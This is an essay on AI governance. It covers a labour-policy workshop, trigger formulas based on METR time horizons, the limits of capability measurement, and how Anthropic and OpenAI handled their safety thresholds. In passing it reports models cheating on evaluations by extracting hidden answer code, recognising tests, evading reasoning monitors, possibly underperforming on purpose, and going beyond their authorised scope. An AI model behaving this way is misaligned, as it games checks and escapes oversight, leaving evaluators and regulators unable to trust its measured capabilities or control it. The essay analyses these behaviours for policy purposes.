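On 29 and 30 July 2026, Partnership on AI and the Windfall Trust brought 46 people to Washington to look for measures that would help workers in more than one future. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* (2026) says about a third of them had ties to industry, including frontier AI companies. The rest came mainly from unions and civil society groups, and several came from international institutions.

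The organisers described two scenarios for 2030, drawing partly on the four in the OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*. In the "Slow" scenario, AI progress slows and mostly affects knowledge work. More people have too few hours or unstable incomes, but the unemployment rate hardly reflects this, so governments feel little pressure to respond. In the "Fast" scenario, AI improves more quickly than it does now and robotics advances too. Jobs disappear faster than new ones appear, and asset owners collect most of the gains before tax and benefit systems can adjust.

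Participants worked in small groups, some on the United States and some on the rest of the world. They revised a starter list of proposals, added their own, and voted for those they found most promising. In the American discussions, these drew more support:

- taxing wealth generated by AI, through capital gains and corporate taxes
- extending collective bargaining to more workers
- expanding programmes such as Medicare and Social Security towards universal services that don't depend on having a job
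- making unemployment insurance more generous and easier to qualify for
- greatly expanding training through community colleges and apprenticeships

Participants in the global discussions favoured open-source models trained on local data and in local languages, and giving workers a say in decisions about AI. They also wanted governments to require impact assessments and worker protections when they buy AI, and to collect data on how AI affects labour around the world.

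Participants disagreed about whether to plan automatic responses. Some groups wanted trigger points that would expand unemployment insurance without a new decision. Others answered that governments have historically built such policies only after a crisis. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* reports that Anthropic has proposed a staged plan of this kind, with wage insurance and capital accounts now, expanded unemployment insurance if unemployment reaches recession levels, and something like a basic income only if it reaches unprecedented levels.

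The American groups and the participants in the global discussions also disagreed about training. The American groups generally gave it priority in both the slow and the fast future, while the global participants were more likely to think it mattered mainly in the slow one. In the fast one, they leaned towards public investment and social protection. If they are right, training is not a no-regret measure, because a course is of little use when the job it leads to has disappeared by graduation.

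Participants also agreed that the public should share in AI's wealth but disagreed about how. Those in the global discussions were wary of loans to countries already deep in debt, and some of the Americans opposed government stakes in leading AI companies. The strongest resistance in the global discussions was to pausing AI agents already in use so that somebody could review their effects. Opponents thought it better to deal with the risks before release.

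Many participants worried that the proposals might be too small for the fast future, which echoes the adaptation researchers' complaint about small steps. The extreme scenario modelled by Korinek and colleagues gives some idea of the gap. In that scenario, labour's share of national income falls from 60% to 45%. A government that taxed only wages, at an unchanged rate, would collect a quarter less revenue as a share of the economy, just as far more people needed its help. More generous unemployment insurance would widen this shortfall unless the government found another source of revenue, so the proposals to tax AI's wealth matter more in this future than any of the other proposals.

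### What the vote can show

The workshop brought together people who build AI and people who represent the workers it could replace. A proposal that both groups support may have a better chance of becoming law, and their objections can reveal overlooked problems. Partnership on AI calls the results a snapshot and planned to refine them in a scenarios report in the autumn and a separate set of recommendations.

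The organisers invited the 46 participants, so the vote can't measure public opinion and no margin of error applies to it. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points for a result of 50%. The organisers also supplied the starter list, after consulting a steering committee of experts from labour, industry and civil society. One of the two organisers, the Windfall Trust, has a policy aim of its own. The Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes it as building a global safety net against joblessness caused by AI. None of this discredits the proposals, but a different group of participants could easily have favoured different ones. The Windfall Trust has also worked with the Collective Intelligence Project on a public dialogue about AI wealth. The project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* argues that informed public deliberation should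 shape the trade-offs in such policies.

The vote also did not test whether the measures were no-regret. Participants chose the proposals they found most promising, and a proposal can be promising because it would do enormous good in one future. In both of their futures, AI also continued to improve and disrupt work. If AI progress stalled instead, a new tax on AI wealth might raise little and still cost money to administer, while more generous unemployment insurance would still help people who lost their jobs for other reasons.

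An alternative is to score each policy against stated criteria, as Jacobs and Imas (2026) do for eleven economic policies in *Economic Policy for AGI*. One of their criteria is durability across scenarios. Both economists work at Google DeepMind, so readers have reason to check the scores, which the published criteria make possible.

Results from existing programmes are a stronger basis than any vote for calling a measure no-regret. AI Frontiers cites an American wage insurance scheme for workers displaced by foreign trade, which is estimated to have raised their chance of employment by 8% to 17% and to have largely paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower benefit payments. This supports calling wage insurance no-regret, at least while there are other jobs to move into. In the fast future, there may be too few of them for it to help.

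## Whether AI gives readable warning early enough

Where no measure suits every future, a government has to learn which future is coming while it still has time to respond. The company in the model-weights example could work out when to start because it assumed a steady doubling time, accurate measurements and an 18-month project. A legislature often needs longer than 18 months, and it can't count on a steady doubling time or accurate measurements.

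### Where the trigger falls when capability doubles

A legislature can use the same formula as the company, here without the safety factor:

trigger = tipping level ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

Suppose AI becomes dangerous when its time horizon reaches 160 hours, meaning that it completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person four working weeks. The 160-hour figure is invented for illustration. Suppose also that a law to deal with the danger takes 24 months to write, pass and bring into force.

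The trigger then depends on the doubling time, and estimates of it have changed. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put it at about seven months since 2019 but noted that progress might have sped up since 2024. In January, METR (2026) repeated the analysis with more tasks and got 89 days for models released since 2024. The latest figure, from November, is about 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information. Four months is a reasonable middle case.

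| Doubling time | Doublings in 24 months | Trigger | An early model above the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.4 | 15 hours | Claude Mythos Preview, at least 16 hours (May 2026) |
| 4 months | 6 | 2.5 hours | GPT-5, 3.6 hours (August 2025) |
| 89 days | 8.2 | 33 minutes | o1, 40 minutes (December 2024) |

All three triggers have passed. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the figure for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. If the 89-day doubling time is right, work on the law should have begun by December 2024, three months before METR published the measure. METR didn't report that doubling time until January 2026, when more than half of the 24 months had passed.

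A different danger level would not help much, because with a four-month doubling time, a tenfold mistake about where the danger begins changes its arrival by only 13 months. If the danger began at 1,600 hours instead of 160, the trigger would be 25 hours. Faisal reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can finish tasks of roughly 40 hours, so it has passed that trigger too.

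Going from 40 hours to 160 takes two doublings. At 3.6 months each, Astra's successors would get there around April 2027. If a legislature started work when Astra came out, its law would take effect in September 2028. By then, the same trend would have reached about 4,000 hours, or two working years. The trend could easily slow before then, but a government that relies on it slowing is also making a forecast.

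### How long the responses take

Two years is fairly quick for a law. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (Reuel and Undheim, 2024) reports that the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act on 21 April 2021 and legislators approved it in March 2024, with duties to begin between 6 and 36 months after publication. In July 2026, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). The earlier of those dates is more than six and a half years after the proposal. With a lead time that long, even a seven-month doubling time would mean setting the trigger at a time horizon of about four minutes, which is roughly what GPT-4 had when it came out in March 2023.

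The technology also changed while the EU was writing the AI Act. The original scheme sorted AI systems by the risk of their intended use. General-purpose models had no obvious place in it, so legislators added a clause for them partway through. Reuel and Undheim think the Act might have been largely ineffective for these models if they had become popular after it passed.

American states can move faster. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which covers frontier models, in December 2025, and it takes effect about a year later, on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). That year doesn't include the time it took to write and pass the bill.

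A president can issue an executive order without a vote, but the next president can revoke it just as easily. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) notes that President Biden's order of October 2023 included binding reporting requirements and that President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Companies can change course even faster. They can stop a training run in days, though a new safeguard takes longer. Anthropic took about seven and a half months to meet the safety goal it set in February 2026.

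With a four-month doubling time and the same invented danger level, these lead times give very different triggers:

| Response | Lead time | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses training | 1 month at most | 135 hours |
| Company builds a new safeguard | 7.5 months | 44 hours |
| State law takes effect after signature | 12 months | 20 hours |
| Legislature writes and passes a new law | 24 months | 2.5 hours |

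If Astra's time horizon is about 40 hours, a company that needs a new safeguard should start work on it now. A government could still respond in time, but only with powers it already has or could create within a few months. This is a strong argument for Winter and Bullock's preparations, since an existing legal power has almost no lead time.

Kolt and colleagues argue that by the time governments have better information, it can be too late for intervention to work. Lockdowns and border closures do the most good early in a pandemic, when officials know least, and may do little once the disease has spread too far to contain. They think the case for intervening in AI could weaken over time for the same reason, so they want governments to be able to act early, on a large scale, and then adjust.

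Existing laws allow some adjustment but don't state what should prompt it. Kolt and colleagues point out that the EU can change the AI Act's list of high-risk systems, but it is unclear what information would lead it to do so. They don't necessarily see this as a defect, because no rule can anticipate every case. Reuel and Undheim are more critical of the Act's threshold for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which is 10^25 arithmetic operations in training. They suggest that the law could have stated criteria for revisiting this number, since more efficient methods could produce equally capable models with less computation. Without such criteria, an agency with the power to act quickly may still spend a year debating whether to use it.

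### What METR can and can't measure

A trigger is useful only if somebody can tell when a model reaches it. METR times skilled people on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, then gives the model six attempts at each task. It fits a curve to estimate how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

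To locate that crossing, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its January set would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. When Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, METR put the model's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, according to Lee. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it takes 15 months to get from 5 hours to 66. A planner with only this measurement would not know the date to within a year.

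The choice of tasks also affects when the trigger is reached. GPT-5 scored 138 minutes on METR's older set of tasks and 214 on the newer one, so it passed the 150-minute trigger for a new law only on the newer set. On the older set, the next leading model to pass the trigger was GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 173 minutes, in November 2025. Using the older set therefore delays the start of the work by three months. In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its method, which lowered recent estimates by up to 20%, but GPT-5's higher score would still be above the trigger.

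In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. The invented danger level is ten times that, at 160 hours. With a four-month doubling time, measurements would have become unreliable 13 months before models reached that level. The 2.5-hour trigger for a new law was well within the reliable range, but models had already passed it. The triggers for faster responses, at 20 hours and above, were outside the range.

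Cheating makes the measurement even less certain. In June, METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that it caught cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways, which imply very different dates for reaching 160 hours if the doubling time is four months:

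| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | When the trend reaches 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 15 months later |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 5 months later |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | At least 3 months earlier |

METR regards none of these figures as a robust measurement. It relied instead on Sol's other test scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. That was sensible, but a company with a 44-hour trigger could have used the same evaluation to argue either that it had about eight months before it needed to start or that it was already late. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, so it tests whether the model can do the task honestly, but a model that can break into its own test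 may be dangerous for that reason alone.

METR has since added much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the update, which was published on 20 November. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update also tests judgement, which matters for automating research. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train models on tasks that a computer can check, so models may improve fastest at those tasks, and that progress may give early warning of dangers such as hacking. It is a poorer guide to when AI will choose good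 research projects by itself.

Public measurements also arrive late. METR needs at least one or two weeks to measure a model, and it skips some models. The longer delay comes from companies keeping their best models to themselves. In its 11-week investigation at Anthropic, METR learned of three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October. It estimated that Anthropic's own capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump.

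If the best model stays private for four months, outsiders lose a doubling of warning. Even evaluators such as METR can see private models' results only when the companies let them, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) explains. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the evidence the company had redacted from METR's report was proprietary and could have helped competitors. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from the report that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". A government would need the redacted evidence to check her conclusion.

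### Tests that models exhaust or recognise

Other tests have become useless soon after they appeared. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the mathematician Terence Tao predicted would "resist AIs for several years at least". Kolt and colleagues recount that earlier models had solved 2% of them before OpenAI's o3 solved more than 25%. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on the hardest tier.

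ARC-AGI-3 uses unfamiliar puzzle environments to test how efficiently a system learns. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, no leading model scored above 1%. About six months later, in September, Astra scored 99.9% with supporting software that included features designed by OpenAI, and 62.7% with the foundation's neutral software, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. A regulator with a trigger at 80% would have had to decide which score counted.

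A third example is how long a problem a model can solve without writing out its reasoning. This is worrying because developers look for dangerous intentions in the written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's time horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, probably at 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra also solved nearly every problem in their test, so they will struggle to measure its successors.

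Once models score near the maximum on a test, it still shows that they have passed a certain level, but not how far past it they are or how fast newer models are improving. The trigger formula needs both. Researchers can write a harder test, but then they have to start a new series of measurements, while scientists studying the North Sea have about a century of tide records.

Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. OpenAI's safety report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The newer model was also better in some tests at evading the systems that monitor its written reasoning.

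If a model deliberately underperformed and showed only half its real time horizon, evaluators would reach the trigger one doubling, or four months, late. That delay matters, but a planner could allow for it with a safety margin. Tests of behaviour have a bigger problem, because a good result can mean either that a model behaves well or that it is hiding bad behaviour. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI may have fixed the fault, or Astra may have recognised what OpenAI was testing. METR had warned in June that it might become more worried if later models showed much less bad behaviour, because they could have learned to avoid detection.

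### Reasons to expect more time

The case for waiting is better than these failures suggest, because indices that combine many tests have risen fairly steadily even as individual tests are replaced. The research group Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score on its Capabilities Index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. Together, these figures imply a doubling time of about 4.3 months, close to METR's latest figure. A government can plan around a steady trend even when each measurement is noisy, as coastal councils do.

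A steady average can hide a jump in one dangerous skill, though. Kolt and colleagues explain that developers can predict quite well how a model's average training error will fall as the model grows, but not which abilities will appear. GPT-3 had a similar structure to its predecessors, but it was larger and could learn a new task from a few examples. If the ability to design a weapon appeared as suddenly as this ability did, a trigger based on the index might not detect it.

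Critics also argue that METR's measure makes AI look more capable than it is. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR compared the models with a small, biased sample of people. METR acknowledges that its tasks are tidier than real work, because a computer can score them and few penalize mistakes.

Companies have now published results from real work. Naam calculates that AI reaches 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's chart are 41 times as high for Google and 33 times as high for OpenAI. If harm depends on success in real work, and the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months, a 33-fold gap would give a government another 20 months. Naam thinks this extra time would increase,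 because OpenAI's real-world figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the chart predicts.

OpenAI's own data is less reassuring at lower success rates. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed 23% of research tasks of two to four hours in March and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so the length of task they could handle at that level of success more than doubled in seven months.

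Which success rate matters depends on the danger. An employer can't replace an accountant with a system that fails half the time, but a hacker can try again. With a 46% chance of success on each attempt, three independent attempts give an 84% chance that at least one works. Naam's 80% figures are therefore a good reason to expect slower disruption of jobs, but a much weaker reason to delay protection against cyberattacks.

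Slow adoption may provide time in the same uneven way. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects of AI to take decades because organisations change slowly. If harm follows a capability by a certain lag, a planner can subtract that lag from the lead time:

trigger = tipping level ÷ 2^((lead time − lag) ÷ doubling time)

With a one-year lag, the trigger for the two-year law rises from 2.5 hours to 20 hours. With a two-year lag, the legislature could safely wait until models reached 160 hours, provided it noticed when they did. A lag of several years is plausible for mass unemployment, because employers have to buy the systems, reorganise the work and satisfy their insurers.

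The lag may be close to zero for a stolen model or an AI system that escapes control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing and had no customers. AI companies also adopt their own systems quickly. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, 62% more than in September. If the danger comes from AI that speeds up AI research, the people best placed to cause it are already among the heaviest users of AI.

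### Combining several signposts

A government can rely on more than one measure. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential growth in other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, but at very different absolute levels. A planner could therefore expect the same trigger formula to be useful in several areas, with a separate danger level for each.

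Suppose a government watches three independent signposts, each with a 20% chance of missing a real danger and a 20% chance of raising a false alarm. If officials act when any one of them reaches its trigger, they will miss the danger less than 1% of the time but face a false alarm 49% of the time. If they wait for two of the three, both chances are about 10%, half those of a single signpost.

This works only if the errors are independent. Three tests taken by a model that recognises tests could easily all fail together, and so could three that rely on the same company's figures. A better set would combine measures with different weaknesses, such as an outside capability test, the success rate on real work inside AI companies, and a count of incidents. A model might deliberately underperform in the outside test, but it would be harder to keep that up through thousands of ordinary tasks without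 the company noticing. Incidents give late warning, but they can reveal a danger no one thought to test for.

Officials could also match the strength of the response to the evidence. One signpost might be enough to start drafting a law or reserve emergency staff, since a false alarm would do little harm at that stage, but they could require two before restricting a company's work. Drafting takes up much of the lead time, so starting it on weak evidence would let them wait for better evidence before imposing restrictions.

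The success rate on real work is the hardest of these signposts for a government to obtain. OpenAI has published its figures twice, and Google has published one set. Naam complains that Anthropic has not released data of the same detail or quality. OpenAI has said AI companies should have to track and report indicators of how much AI is speeding up AI development. Such a rule would take time to pass, and it would need to be in force well before the triggers that depend on it.

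## Whether institutions act when a trigger is reached

Even if a government has the figures it needs and a signpost reaches its trigger in good time, somebody still has to start the prepared action, usually while it is expensive and the danger has not yet arrived. Climate planners have been writing triggers for more than a decade but have much less experience of acting on them.

### Triggers on the coast

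*Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation* (Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 238 papers. Only 18 identified indicators to monitor, and 13 set values that would start the next action, typically so that a computer model could generate pathways. The review reports that few governments have fully carried out a pathways plan. Planning rules mostly expect a fixed plan, and officials are reluctant to tell developers that the conditions for a site may change. Developers also want quick profits, and the politicians who grant permission work to short electoral cycles.

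Haasnoot helped devise the method, so she and her colleagues had little reason to understate its success. But many of the plans are still new, and a council whose first trigger is decades away has not yet had to decide whether to act on it.

Some planners deliberately leave the thresholds vague at first because the parties can't agree on how much risk is acceptable. That makes a plan easier to adopt but postpones the argument. American courts have also rejected adaptive water plans because agencies didn't specify how they would meet their legal duties. In another case in the review, officials learned how uncertain sea-level rise is and used that uncertainty to justify fixed defences, partly because they didn't want to prescribe actions that might be hard to enforce later.

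Byron Shire, on the coast of New South Wales, had a precise trigger. Since 1988, the council has let people build on land threatened by the sea, on condition that they move or remove the building when the erosion comes too close. CoastAdapt's *Byron Shire Council* gives the trigger as 20 metres from the eroding bank in the most exposed zone and 50 metres for land further inland. New buildings in the exposed zone must be modular, so that a four-wheel-drive vehicle can move them.

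In 2011, the council published an audit of Belongil Beach. Of the 28 beachfront properties, 16 had houses or extensions that the condition covered, and eight of those may have reached the trigger. As far as the council knew, none of the eight owners had moved anything. Thirteen structures on the beach stood within 10 metres of the bank. The council then told the owners how close their buildings were to the bank.

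The council won every case that landowners brought over planned retreat between 1989 and 2006, according to The Echo's *Planned retreat defendable* (2016). The policy was weaker politically. *Byron's iconic surfing beaches still under threat* (Lovejoy, 2016) describes the council's controlling faction pushing to replace retreat with protective works, despite a warning from a state government department. Later that year, the council settled two lawsuits by letting owners keep their existing protective works, but said this did not affect its policy of planned retreat (Dobney, 2016, *Byron council settles Belongil court cases*).

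A rock wall can keep the trigger from being reached. If it holds the bank in place, the distance between the bank and the house stops shrinking and the owner never has to move, even as the beach in front wears away.

Byron's council had a measurable trigger, houses that could be moved and a good record in court. But an owner would have lost a beachfront home if the council had enforced the trigger, and the councillors who could have insisted on enforcement needed local votes.

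The Thames Estuary plan has a better record, since the Environment Agency brought important deadlines forward after its ten-year review. So far, however, the agency has mainly revised the schedule, which costs much less than raising walls. The plan will cost an estimated £16 billion, and IET's *Funding gap in crucial plan to protect London from flooding* reports that not all of the money has been secured.

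Governments find it easier to act after a disaster. After Hurricane Sandy flooded New York, residents were less willing to accept risk, and New York used adaptive pathways to make near-term decisions.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

AI companies' triggers are newer, but at least one company has acted on one. In May 2025, Anthropic activated stronger safeguards, which it calls ASL-3, because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed little risk of helping novices make chemical or biological weapons. Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) describes what happened inside the company. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led work on the version of the policy that dropped the pledge to pause, so he is defending his own decision as well as reporting on it.

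He believes the old policy made Anthropic's models much harder to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their rules). Researchers built classifiers to block dangerous requests largely because of pressure from the policy. Other teams then had to run the classifiers cheaply, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and decide who deserved an exemption. These teams had different managers and other priorities, but a public goal gave them a reason to cooperate.

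The effect on security was more mixed. The company worked hard to limit how much data could leave its network, which makes it harder to steal a model's weights. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet but worries that it took attention from many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks.

People generally understood the next, much stricter level of safeguards to require protection against state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down almost as much. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the capabilities, because finding otherwise would have obliged Anthropic to stop. He doesn't think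 the company made any unreasonable judgements as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

Anthropic removed it by dropping the obligation. The company argues that if one developer pauses alone, the least careful developers set the pace. Karnofsky adds that rivals would have treated a pause as an opportunity, and that Anthropic would have looked deluded because it couldn't have shown anyone convincing evidence of danger.

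Karnofsky also says that a pause by one company was never a main aim. He wanted the policies to push companies to build safeguards, give regulators practices to copy, and help people agree on the risks. METR's original proposal for such policies even suggested an escape clause. A company could continue if its rivals' work posed unacceptable risks, as long as it told its employees, board and the government that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now doubts that such an announcement would have led anyone to act.

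In a long comment below Karnofsky's post, one critic says that on more than a dozen occasions Anthropic employees described the policy as binding, and calls the change "a meaningful breaking of a promise". The commenter had also told employees that the security goal was unachievable, but they dismissed the warning. On the improved safeguards, the commenter estimates that about ten hours' work is enough to jailbreak basically any model, but admits to having thought about this for only about five hours.

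Karnofsky replies to the general complaint by pointing out that the policy always allowed revisions, but he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. That is a large concession, because outsiders who thought the company would stop at a known point had less reason to demand a law requiring it to.

On either account, the policy changed what Anthropic did while complying was manageable, and the company rewrote it before complying became very burdensome. Karnofsky compares a good commitment to a runner aiming for a personal best, which works better than aiming for a world record. This is sensible advice for motivating a company, but it is less helpful for deciding whether a model is safe, because a model can still be dangerous when the company has done all it can.

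Anthropic later decided to delay its next flagship model by at least six weeks, though no pledge required it to. This supports Karnofsky's view that a flexible policy still leaves room for caution, but six weeks is far shorter than the years he thought the old security goal might take.

### OpenAI and the Critical threshold

OpenAI faced its most serious test in August 2026. Under its 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability needed safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm before it could be released, and a model with "Critical" capability needed them during development too. If OpenAI had not yet specified the safeguards for a Critical model, it was supposed to halt further development until it had.

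On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It named Astra its first Critical model on 1 September and two days later began a restricted release, in which only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

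OpenAI therefore acted on its trigger before it was sure that the model had crossed the threshold, which is better than Byron's council managed. It is harder to say whether OpenAI did everything the framework required. Pausing only the work that fell short of the new requirements satisfies the rule if those requirements were strict enough for a Critical model. But OpenAI wrote the requirements, decided which work met them, and judged that the remaining risk was acceptable, so an outsider can confirm that it followed a procedure but can't tell whether the procedure was adequate. OpenAI started the release 27 days after it first announced the possible danger.

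OpenAI took a stronger step later in September, when it shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, reportedly because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). This one decision is only limited evidence of how OpenAI will treat its next model.

### Promises that nobody wrote down

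Some critics think AI systems crossed the important thresholds years ago. They propose "retroactive" if-then commitments, under which companies would act as if they had made promises in 2020 and had to keep them now. A commitment written in 2020 might well have required developers to pause if an AI system deceived people or pretended to share their aims. Models have since done both in tests, or come close enough that people disagree about whether they did. These critics think companies should therefore pause until safety researchers agree on how to address such behaviour and the companies have done what the researchers recommend.

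The proposal is a useful check on gradual change. People who see slightly worse behaviour every few months may never find a moment that seems to call for action, even if the latest model would have horrified them in 2020.

But someone inventing a 2020 promise today knows what has happened since and can choose a threshold that models have crossed. People in 2020 may also have imagined deception by a far more powerful system. Someone who feared that a deceptive AI could escape and seize a power grid might have answered differently if told that it would mislead a tester but fail at tasks such as booking a flight. It would be fairer to check whether companies or governments kept the promises they actually published, revised them before the trigger, or reinterpreted them afterwards. Anthropic revised its first policy before the trigger was reached.

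Other critics conclude that conditional promises have failed altogether, and that campaigners should ask for rules that apply immediately, such as licensing or legal liability for harm. Defenders of conditional promises reply that politicians have shown even less interest in slowing AI directly. Both could be right, because weak political support makes it difficult to pass a strict rule now and to enforce a conditional one later.

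### Why AI companies differ from the sea

An AI company writes its own thresholds, chooses the tests and decides how to interpret the results, whereas a coastal council can't choose a way of measuring the sea that makes it appear lower. When a result depends on how evaluators treat cheating, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol, a company could, without falsifying anything, choose the method that lets it continue.

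The person who reads a tide gauge also doesn't lose money by reporting a high tide. Karnofsky's account shows how strongly the consequences of a test can influence the people who interpret it, so harsher consequences can lead them to report the results less honestly. This is one of his better arguments for softer commitments, although it also supports having somebody else interpret the test.

Competition gives a company more to lose from delay than a town has. If London raises its flood walls too early, it wastes money but doesn't lose customers to a rival, as a company that delays might. Uncertainty about the threshold is another obstacle. In the climate experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg that Mengesha cites, this uncertainty alone made cooperation collapse.

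A simplified game, with invented numbers, shows why. Ten players can each put up to £20 into a pool. If the pool is too small, every player loses £40. When everyone knows the pool needs £100, each player's fair share is £10. If the other nine have each paid their share, the last player can avoid losing £40 by paying £10, so paying is an easy choice.

Now suppose the pool needs somewhere between £50 and £150, with every amount equally likely. Once the pool reaches £50, each extra pound reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth 40p to the player who pays and £4 to the group, so a selfish player keeps the pound. If all ten reason this way, they lose £40 each, although they could have guaranteed their safety for £15 each.

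Mengesha blames the collapse on players' doubts about how others will respond, but the width of the range matters more. In this game, even a player who knew exactly what the others would pay would have a reason to hold back. If the pool needs between £90 and £110, each pound within that range cuts the chance of disaster by five percentage points and is worth £2 to the player who pays it. Similarly, groups in Barrett and Dannenberg's 2014 experiments often avoided disaster when the range was narrow and almost always failed when it was wide.

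AI seems to have a wide "grey zone", Karnofsky's term for the gap between being unable to show that a risk is low and being able to persuade others that it is high. More than nine months after Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk they addressed was high, despite running a well-funded randomised trial. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that companies would cross early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough to win support for global action.

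The experiments may even make cooperation between AI companies look too easy. Every player loses if the group fails, and one player's payment helps the others only by making that shared loss less likely. When an AI company pauses, it can also give its rivals a competitive advantage. Karnofsky thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would welcome such a pause as a chance to catch up. Better information about the threshold would do little to change the behaviour of a company that doesn't believe in the danger.

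### Triggers set by outsiders

Mengesha wants some triggers to come from outside the companies and to include measures of harm to society. For example, a regulator could count serious cyberattacks that used AI. A company can't lower that number by changing its own test, though it could still dispute whether its model was responsible.

Outsiders need access to private results to set triggers based on capability, and they need enough independence to report bad news. Karnofsky says impartial reviewers are hard to find. Many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organisations and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review the company. He thinks government agencies are unlikely to want to comment publicly on a particular company's risks. A law could give an agency that duty and a budget for it, which would remove the donors' influence.

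Having an outside body set the trigger would help with biased readings but would not ensure a response. In Byron, a body other than the homeowners set the trigger, and that body still failed to get the houses moved.

### Automatic legal effect

The council's conditions depended on somebody to enforce them. A law could instead make a developer's permission expire when a signpost reaches its trigger, so that the developer needs a new decision to continue. An official who wanted to avoid a difficult decision would then leave the restriction in place rather than leave the danger unaddressed. Some participants in the Washington workshop wanted the same kind of automatic trigger for unemployment insurance.

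Automatic rules will sometimes stop harmless work. Suppose an automatic 30-day hold on a model costs $300 million, and a danger that nobody stops costs $10 billion. If officials would otherwise do nothing, and the hold always prevents the damage, the rule is worthwhile when more than 3% of alarms are real. If officials would have responded to half the real alarms anyway and ignored all the false ones, that threshold rises to about 6%. Automatic rules are therefore easiest to justify where officials have often failed to act.

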